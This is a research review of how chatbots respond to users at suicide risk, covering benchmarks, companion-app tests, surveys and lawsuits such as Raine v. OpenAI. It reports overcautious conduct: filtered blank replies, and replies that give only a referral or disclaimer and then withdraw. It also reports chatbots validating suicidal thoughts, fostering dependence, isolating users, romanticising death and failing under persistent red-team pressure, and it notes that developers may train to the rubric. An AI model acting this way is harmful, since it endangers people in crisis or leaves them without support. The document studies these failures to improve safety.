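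*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. One AI model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, and has two conversations of up to 30 turns as each user. A second model grades each transcript by answering up to 35 short questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. Testing one company's chatbot costs about $220. The test scores only the text of the replies, so a company gets no credit for a crisis banner or a notice to a parent.

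Automated graders need checking against people. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians grade each of 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main AI grader scored 0.81 with their majority view. In about 5% of pairs of clinicians' ratings, one clinician gave the best grade and the other gave the worst. The four AI graders missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

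Some developers still have people score the replies. GeekWire describes a test by the startup mpathic in which trained clinicians scored every one. This is slower than using an AI grader but avoids its errors.

### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models in a test for the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. An AI model drafted most of the rubrics, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more.

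Three AI graders vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. For example, a reply that meets criteria weighted 18 and 12 and misses one weighted 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The models' scores ranged from 41.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 88.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, with a median of 71.4%. The Claude and Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored between 67% and 76%. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians wrote them with the rubric in view. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but it doesn't measure how well a counsellor would do unprepared.

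| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Specific, usable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation, meaning steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

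A company that tested only for harmful text would find little left to fix. De-escalation has far more room for improvement, and a model already on the market scores 74.6% on it. The criteria in the bottom row matter less than they seem to, because clinicians gave them only about 5% of the total weight. They appear in most rubrics because the drafting instructions asked for them.

Replies scored about the same on average when the user was planning to harm themselves (70.0%) as when they were already doing so (71.9%).

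Reply length affects the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply ran to 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a crisis line's details and a safety plan take up space. But 747 words take about three minutes to read, which is a lot to ask of someone in crisis. VERA-MH's rubric penalizes help offered in an overwhelming form, so a long reply that scores well on one test could score poorly on the other.

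Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts, and the newer Fable 5.1 did so in 1.7%. Fable 5's rate was 34.2% when the user was growing more agitated but only 0.8% when the conversation was about suicide planning, so a filter seems to have reacted more to hostility than to danger. The filter may belong to Anthropic or to the service the researchers used to access the model, and Claude's own app may behave differently.

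The models seem able to do most of what their replies lacked. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion its reply had missed. The models usually preferred their own reply, but could usually pick out the one that met the criterion when told what the criterion was. This pattern accounted for 85% of the weight they had lost on missed criteria. It suggests that clinicians and AI developers have different ideas of a good reply, but not whose idea helps people more.

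### What the 35.3% figure means for referrals

Counting repeat runs, the models met every criterion for recognising a crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the final reply left out at least one action the clinicians had specified about sources of help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

A reply could fail in this way and still urge the user to call a friend or see a doctor. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 200 of the 12,824 conversations and looked for any encouragement to contact a person or service:

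- 94.5% contained some route to human help, and 82% had one in the final reply.
- 77% named a crisis line or emergency service at some point.
- 8% offered nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed.
- 5.5% offered no route to human help at all (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.6%).

Only about two in every hundred recognised crises (5.5% of 35.3%, or 1.9%) ended without any offer of human help. This assumes that every reply meeting all the criteria on sources of help did offer some.

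These models therefore have little room to refer people more often once they recognise a crisis, but uptake could rise much more. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people in crisis get a referral and 16.1% of those referred use it, the cautious estimate for the control group in the Koko trial. About 16 people would reach a service. Referring the other two would add about 0.3 people on average, while raising uptake to 20.5%, as Koko's short exchange may have done, would add more than four. Koko's users differ from the simulated users in this test, but the gap between the two gains is wide.

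About a third of the conversations fall outside this calculation because the model did not meet a criterion for recognising the crisis. Some of those replies may have included a referral anyway. Clinicians agreed on only 75% of their judgements about recognition, partly because their instructions did not specify whether a reply must name the danger or can act on it without naming it.

In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the final reply left out a route to help that an earlier reply had offered. A panel that stays on screen, like the one Google announced for Gemini, would keep a route to help visible without any change to the model.

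Rein and colleagues cite a study in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 on VERA-MH for guiding users to human care. These scores look much worse than the other results, probably because VERA-MH's top grade requires specific crisis resources, encouragement to see professionals and friends, and attention to whatever puts the person off seeking help. A chatbot that only gives a phone number would score poorly, and the trials of referral prompts suggest that a number alone is a weak referral.

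### Companion apps

Referrals are much rarer in companion apps, where users talk to invented friends, partners or therapists. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these apps, Character.AI and Replika, alongside four general-purpose chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They had an AI model play six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and was planning suicide in the other half. The researchers used the public versions of the products, so the results include the effects of any instructions and filters the companies add.

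Crisis referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The AI grader also counted harmful behaviour, such as playing down the danger or steering the user away from other people. It found an average of 15.1 instances per conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the others. At least five instances appeared in:

- 77% to 93% of conversations with the companion apps, depending on the app and character
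- 83% with Grok 4.3
- 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 17% with GPT-5.5
- 10% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but did about as badly as the companion apps. When users went from suicidal thoughts to planning, the share of conversations with at least five harmful instances fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok.

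The worst result came from a Character.AI character presented as a therapist. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for mental health, and even these showed pronounced limitations in situations involving risk.

The exact figures depend on a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also graded an OpenAI product. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions but did not check the grades. The grader read transcripts, so it would have missed any crisis banner shown outside them. One of the three Character.AI characters was a bully, but the "best friend" character did almost as badly. Character.AI's results for teenagers may apply only to those who get around its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. These limitations are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 5.4% against 82.9%.

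If companion apps gave referrals as often as general-purpose chatbots, about 77 more of every 100 users in crisis would get one. But companion apps have far fewer users. Liao and colleagues cite more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI in 2024, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million a week. If the same share of users were in crisis on both, and ChatGPT left out referrals as often as the average model in DistressBench, similar numbers of people in crisis would get no referral from each product. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that regulators could get referrals to as many more people by having one small company improve its product as by having the largest do so.

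### Refusal and withdrawal

A chatbot can avoid harmful text by saying very little, but clinicians worry about how that feels to the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by UL Research Institutes and Sentio University in which 43 American clinicians and trainees played fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. The clinicians graded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model with public training data.

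Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific source of help and 14% invited the client to go on talking. By the seventh message, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite the client to continue as at the start. Judd and colleagues argue that someone who has confided in a chatbot could take this as rejection. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, an earlier comparison of several models, raised a similar concern about empathetic replies that don't keep the conversation going.

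The finding is tentative because only one person graded each reply and few members of the public use OLMo. A reply can also be welcoming without an explicit invitation, and repeating the same invitation seven times in a row would sound mechanical.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot that engages more is also safer. They gave eight models about 3,200 real social media posts about suicide or self-harm, and counted replies that offered only a referral or a disclaimer as refusals. Most models almost never refused, and the model that refused most did so 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts. Poor replies were much more common. On the main set, taken from a Reddit support forum, an AI grader found at least one problem in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model. Most often, the reply didn't pay attention to what the person had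 written.

When the researchers then gave the models labels for the suicidal themes in each post, the models refused less often, but their replies to the forum posts did not become safer, and for four of the eight models they became riskier. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of problematic replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models began to recommend irrelevant or unreliable sources of help. Problems also increased in five of six comparisons when the researchers altered two models internally so that they almost stopped refusing.

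A response protocol written with clinicians worked much better, reducing problems in 22 of 24 comparisons. It told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and connect the person to support, with different advice for three levels of concern. When models had both the protocol and the labels, 2% to 3% of replies to the forum posts had a problem.

The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the rubric, so replies that follow the protocol should score well on the rubric. Most of the models were small, and people wrote the posts for other people, not for chatbots. But a company can easily add such a protocol to the standing instructions its chatbot already receives. Goel and colleagues give good reason to think that poor replies often result from inadequate guidance, which a company can fix without waiting for a better model.

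### Long conversations

Safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer, but researchers have trouble measuring by how much. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several. The longer conversations may have been harder, and only the final reply counted toward the score, so the difference does not prove that replies get worse as a conversation continues.

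Scale AI's testers also held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a small Google model, trying to draw out bad behaviour, and succeeded in 18. The most common failure was going along with the user instead of intervening, followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions. The results show that one model can fail under persistent pressure, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter these failures.

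Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, to find out when replies start to go wrong. The clinicians' agreement was 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers dropped the analysis.

Even 40 exchanges may be short compared with real use. Some people return to the same chatbot for months, and it may retain what they told it. VERA-MH starts every conversation with no history, so it cannot detect a problem that builds up over weeks.

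### What a high score means

A chatbot's score depends first on who defines a good reply. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, scored 76.4% on DistressBench. The two tests use different conversations and rubrics, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

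Clinicians agree more about the parts of a reply than about the whole reply. In DistressBench, they gave the same verdict on about 90% of the criteria for sources of help, which only required checking whether something was there, but they agreed much less on whether a reply was fit to send. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those the clinician would not have sent. A ten-point gain therefore means that a model met more of the criteria, but a clinician might not think its replies much better.

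Companies may also train their models to meet the criteria on the list. VERA-MH's simulated users are public, which makes this easier. Scale AI keeps half of its conversations private to guard against it. Even training done in good faith can go wrong if the model learns to add another resource and disclaimer to every reply.

The simulated users are also a weakness. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the AI-played users 4 out of 5 for how realistically they portrayed people with mental health problems, but only 3 out of 5 for how they communicated, and some repeated themselves. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. This matters because chatbots have the most difficulty recognising people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. Someone in a real crisis may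 be drunk, type half a sentence or leave after the first reply. The tests are mostly in English, and DistressBench assumes American crisis services.

No one has linked scores on these tests to whether people later sought help, attempted suicide or died. VERA-MH's grader can score real transcripts, so a company could start by scoring conversations it already has, with users' consent, and checking whether people who received higher-scoring replies were more likely to press the crisis line button. People in worse distress would get different replies and might also behave differently, so a convincing answer would need random assignment.

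### Ending the conversation or continuing it

A chatbot can stop after giving a crisis line's number or keep talking with the person. The case for stopping is that nobody has shown these longer conversations to be safe. Each further reply is another chance to say something harmful, and the companion app results show how harmful a 20-turn conversation can be. A warm, always available chatbot may also take the place of human contact. Crisis line counsellors can arrange other help, and callers usually end a call feeling better. A fixed message with a number is predictable, and a regulator can easily check that it appears.

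One argument for continuing the conversation is that many people don't contact the services they are shown: in the Koko trial, most of those who only saw a list of services did not report using one. If the chatbot stops, many of them are alone again and may feel turned away. Many suicidal crises pass within hours, so a conversation that fills the time could itself be valuable. Judd and colleagues cite research in which asking patients about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. They also cite evidence that treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. The evidence they cite comes from human clinicians and may not apply to chatbots.

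As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 people call if the chatbot stops and 16 if it continues. Stopping gains four calls but ends the conversation for the 84 people who would not have called. If continuing helps each of those 84 a twentieth as much as a call would, the two policies are about equal, and if it helps them more, continuing is better. If continuing harms them on average, stopping is better. Stopping might even reduce calls if people feel rejected. The example shows that the decision depends mainly on whether the rest of the conversation does good or harm, which no test of replies has measured.

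Continuing the conversation seems more reasonable for the better general-purpose chatbots. They rarely write anything plainly harmful, and the clinicians' protocol in *Risk and Refusal* reduced both refusals and risky replies. The chatbot can give a crisis line number early, repeat it and keep talking, while still withholding dangerous details about methods. For an app that behaves like the companion products in Singapore's study, a fixed message and a working link to a crisis line would probably be safer than another 19 turns of conversation.

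Large companies have used both policies, so they could compare the two in a randomised trial that gives everyone the crisis line's details.

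## Surveys, users' accounts and deaths linked to chatbots

Tests of chatbot replies mostly use invented users. Surveys, personal accounts and lawsuits concern real people, so they can show how many confide in chatbots and what some believe happened as a result. Hardly any of this evidence compares chatbot users with similar non-users, so it is better at showing that a chatbot can help or harm someone than at showing which happens more often.

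### How many people ask chatbots for support

A team led by RAND surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports a survey of adults under 50 from a commercial panel. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a larger nationwide survey of teenagers.

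| Survey | People | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, October 2025 | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49 | Used AI for mental health support every week | 35.2% |
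| Survey cited by Aquilina | Almost 11,000 people aged 13–17 | Used chatbots for mental health support | 25% |

The share of respondents who had sought advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in under a year, though adding "stressed" to the question may account for some of the rise. Regular use did not grow. In the first survey, 65.5% of users, or 8.6% of all respondents, sought advice at least monthly. In the second, 42.8% of users did, or 8.2% of all respondents. Most of the new users seem to have tried chatbots once or to use them rarely.

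The 35.2% figure for adults is probably too high. In another large American survey, from spring 2025, only about 26% of adults used AI weekly for any purpose. Younger adults use AI more and use was growing, which may explain part of the gap, but people who join commercial survey panels also spend more time online than most people.

None of these questions is about suicide. A teenager who asks how to calm down before an exam counts the same as one who wants to die, so the surveys are weak evidence of how many people at risk confide in a chatbot. The closest figure is still OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

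In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. They may still have talked to someone about the problem itself. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely than others to use a chatbot for advice (27.7% did so). But based on the survey's percentages, about 70% of those who had sought a chatbot's advice had not spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months.

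### Users who say a chatbot saved them

The most cited account of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students using the companion app Replika, published in 2024 by Bethanie Maples and colleagues. Thirty students (3%) said that the chatbot had stopped them from suicide. In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Omary and Huddleston (2026) point out that the students volunteered this. Their answers are therefore less likely to reflect a leading question, and other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

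It is harder to say what the 30 students were reporting. Later writers have described it variously as an end to suicidal thoughts, an attempt that did not happen and a life saved. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts, and attempts are far more common than deaths. At the American suicide rate, there would be about 0.14 suicides a year among 1,006 people. The students were unusually lonely (90% were lonely by the study's measure), but even at twenty times the national rate there would be about three deaths a year. Replika therefore cannot have prevented close to 30 deaths unless the students had used it for many years. It could have interrupted 30 episodes of suicidal thinking, and perhaps some attempts.

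Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those episodes would have passed anyway. The survey also reached only living, current users of Replika, so it missed students who had died or had quit because the app made them feel worse. The same problem affects the reports of crisis line callers who said follow-up calls had kept them alive. Such answers are good evidence that people felt helped, and they suggest what a proper study should test.

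Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, suggest that a warm, validating chatbot could persuade a young person that they have enough support, and so put off telling a parent or seeing a professional while their symptoms get worse. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line, an American text service that chatbots might partly replace, but the concern is reasonable. They also cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

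Reports of harm need the same caution. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. This survey and the Replika survey covered different people and products, which limits any comparison, but the 13.0% is more than four times the share of Replika users who reported being saved. It is also surprisingly high given how rarely the leading general-purpose chatbots encourage suicide in tests. Many of the adolescents may have used companion apps, and some may have counted any reply that discussed suicide as encouragement. A survey that also collected the conversations could show whether either explanation is right.

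### Do heavy users have worse mental health?

Zuromski and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no prospective research had measured how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help. There also seem to be no published population studies of chatbot use and suicidal behaviour in adults, and no cohort studies, which would follow many people over time and compare those who use chatbots with those who don't.

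The most closely related large study, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored about one point higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it. People who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher than those who never did, so symptoms did not keep rising with use. Personal use was associated with higher scores, but use for work or school was not. One of the scale's nine questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the main results combine it with the other eight.

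A difference of one point is small, and Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a large longitudinal study cited in the review of adolescent studies, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI.

*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming, and their difference was slightly larger. Using AI for programming is unlikely to cause depression, so these small differences more plausibly reflect the kinds of students who use AI for each purpose.

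These studies make it unlikely that ordinary AI use has a large effect on the average adult's mood. They cannot detect serious harm or benefit among the small number of people who discuss suicide with a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues propose following adolescents who have recently had suicidal thoughts. Researchers would ask them several times a day about their mood and whom they have turned to, and link the answers to chat transcripts that the adolescents agree to share. This would at least show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise or fall after a conversation.

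### Raine v. OpenAI

In the best-known lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. No court has ruled on the facts.

The family's main allegation is that ChatGPT's replies encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and isolated him from the people close to him. According to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, they also allege that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. OpenAI did not yet send alerts to parents, so it had no established way to tell the family.

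OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company says he also wrote that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him. PC Gamer quotes another passage attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

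OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still write something harmful in between, and someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts is the kind of person a harmful reply might affect. OpenAI's defence also points to a weakness in referral. If a teenager received more than 100 referrals and none led to effective help, repeating the advice was not working. Suggesting that he contact a trusted person would have been especially weak advice if he had said that such people were ignoring him.

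### The San Francisco proceeding and other cases

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with others from around California. One judge now handles their shared pretrial questions in a proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

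Of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination, five were wrongful death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The litigation is still at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

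Much of the argument is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defective product caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI says, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. The ruling will greatly affect who pays, but it won't establish how often chatbots cause harm.

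Families allege different failures in their complaints. The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleges that ChatGPT gave a harmful reply, approving of his decision on the morning he died, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. The allegation about emergency services concerns escalation, which would be difficult for a global product. OpenAI would have needed a way to reach responders in Lebanon, and it does not contact emergency services about suicide risk even in the United States.

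In October 2026 eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of various illegal practices, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of the claims resemble those states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. In an earlier suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

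### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Sophie had used as a therapist named Harry. Her parents did not sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR.

ChatGPT had recommended 988 to Reiley's daughter, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The alleged failure is therefore less about a harmful reply than about referral, which had no known result, and escalation, since nobody was told. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be right, but many people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and nobody can tell from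 the log whom she would have told without one.

Her case strongly supports making it easier to involve someone else. She already had a therapist and a close friend, so a message to either would not have required finding a new service. A feature like Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched more than a year later, might have alerted one of them if she had agreed to set it up.

### Why a count of cases cannot give a rate

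Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles describing 36 cases in which someone's mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. The cases included psychosis, self-harm and suicide. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, the articles reported severe outcomes disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but journalists are also more likely to cover a teenager's death.

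Cases become public when a family finds the chat log, connects it with the death and decides to speak. These steps depend on publicity, access to the person's passwords, and lawyers as well as on the chatbot, so the growth from about a dozen coordinated lawsuits to 33 in ten months doesn't measure a change in how dangerous ChatGPT is. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people at similar risk used a chatbot, and they would need to compare them with people who did not.

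With so many users, coincidence alone would produce many cases. If a chatbot has a billion weekly users and their suicide rate is roughly the world rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If one in ten of those people had mentioned suicidal thoughts to it in their last weeks, about 9,000 families a year could find a conversation about suicide on a relative's phone.

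The known cases number in the dozens. They could have occurred whether chatbots cause many deaths, cause none or prevent more than they cause.

### What a chat log can still show

The calculation explains why someone who died by suicide had probably used a popular chatbot, but it can't show whether the chatbot's replies did harm. If a person says they want to confide in their mother and the chatbot talks them out of it, the number of users has no bearing on whether that reply was harmful. Similarly, doctors can establish that a drug contributed to one patient's death without knowing how many patients it kills.

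A log is the strongest evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death when it shows that the person went from undecided to resolved after a reply, or acted on information they first learned from the chatbot. It is weaker evidence when a reply merely failed to help, because we have to guess what a better reply would have achieved. The whole log matters too, since a few pages out of 1,800 can make a chatbot look much better or worse than it was. Even a complete log leaves out conversations with other people, other websites and whatever else happened that day. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so a chatbot may contribute to a death without being the only cause.

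Logs could provide evidence about rates if researchers had enough of them. In a case-control study, reviewers would compare the logs of users who died by suicide with those of users who had expressed similar suicidal thoughts and survived, without knowing who had died. If they found a seriously harmful reply in 10 of every 100 logs from people who died and 4 of every 100 from people who survived, the odds of having received such a reply would be about 2.7 times as high among those who died. This would not prove that the replies caused the deaths, because people who are more determined to die may press a chatbot harder and draw out worse replies. The study would still be far more informative than a longer list of lawsuits. It would need a company's cooperation, access to death records and strict protection of privacy.

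### The case that chatbots save lives

Omary and Huddleston's essay opposes the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require everyone to verify their age before using a generative AI chatbot and bar under-18s from companion chatbots. They argue that the bill could lead to deaths. Roughly half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help, because of stigma, cost or fear of involuntary treatment, and a chatbot may be the most reliable support available to some of them. They add that companies facing penalties of $100,000 per violation would stop trying to help and show only a hotline number.

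Harm is easier to see than benefit. A death may leave a chat log and a grieving family who want answers, while someone who felt better and went to bed does not make the news. The worry about penalties is plausible, since clinicians have criticised chatbots that offer a phone number and end the conversation.

The essay's evidence that chatbots save lives is thin. It consists mainly of the 30 Replika users and the first RAND survey, in which 92.7% of users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. That survey covered feelings of sadness, anger or nervousness, but did not measure suicidal thoughts. McBain and colleagues warn that users may rate advice as helpful because chatbots flatter them. No direct reply to the essay seems to have appeared, but Zuromski and colleagues object more generally that perceived helpfulness does not establish safety. The suggestion that there may be dozens of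 good outcomes for every bad one is a guess.

The essay also argues that if chatbots were an important cause of suicide among adolescents, the suicide rate should have risen as they spread, but it levelled off and fell slightly after 2018. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, and the 988 Lifeline, which started four months earlier, could also have affected the rate. A 1% change in American suicides would be fewer than 500 deaths a year, too few to pick out from the national trend. For the same reason, the recent fall can't be credited to chatbots.

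The bill's age checks and its ban should be judged separately. Age checks would affect every chatbot, including those that nearly always refer people in crisis to human help. The ban would cover only companion products, which seldom make such referrals in tests, but these include Replika, the source of the essay's most striking evidence. Whether a ban saves lives depends on whether teenagers talk to a friend instead, move to a better chatbot or tell no one. A survey of the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI could have provided some early evidence.

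## Comparing the evidence and dividing effort

Each layer of suicide prevention has a different kind of evidence behind it, from national death records to graded chatbot transcripts. The table gives the best evidence for each layer.

| Layer | Best design so far | Outcome measured | Size of effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and economic conditions | National trends | Deaths | Unknown | Too many things change at once |
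| Access to means | Before-and-after comparisons, some of which allow for earlier trends | Deaths | Pesticide bans: 7% to 45% fewer suicides; barriers: about 91% fewer at the site | Switching to other methods; other causes of the fall |
| Chatbot reply | Tests with simulated users | Text of the reply | The median model scores 71% | No link to what users do next |
| Referral | Randomised trials | Use of a crisis service, or clicks towards one | Koko: 49% against 40% of those who replied; Dutch trial: no difference | Nobody verified use; neither trial involved a current chatbot |
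| Crisis lines | Ratings of calls; national and state comparisons | Distress; deaths | Less distress; deaths at ages 15 to 34 were 11% below projection, but a second study found no fall | Callers might have felt better anyway; the projection may be wrong |
| Safety plans with follow-up | Trials and cohort comparisons | Attempts and deaths combined | 43% lower risk | Nobody knows how much the plan itself adds |
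| Escalation | Comparison of veterans above and below a risk cut-off | Attempts; deaths | 5% fewer recorded attempts, no detectable change in deaths | The alerts went to clinicians, not to families or police |

The table has no row for harm from chatbots because lawsuits and chat logs describe individual cases and cannot give a rate. Researchers can almost never randomise a study with enough participants to count deaths.

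### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Measures tend to work better when they are hard to ignore or need nothing from the person in crisis. Pesticide bans reduce deaths more reliably than licences for buyers, and programmes in which staff phone patients have better results than those that send letters. A pop-up led doctors to screen for suicide risk ten times as often as a note in the patient's chart did. A crisis banner is easy to ignore, since the user can close it, and it relies on the user to make the call. The pattern has exceptions, such as the warm handoffs in Copenhagen, which did not reduce suicide attempts.

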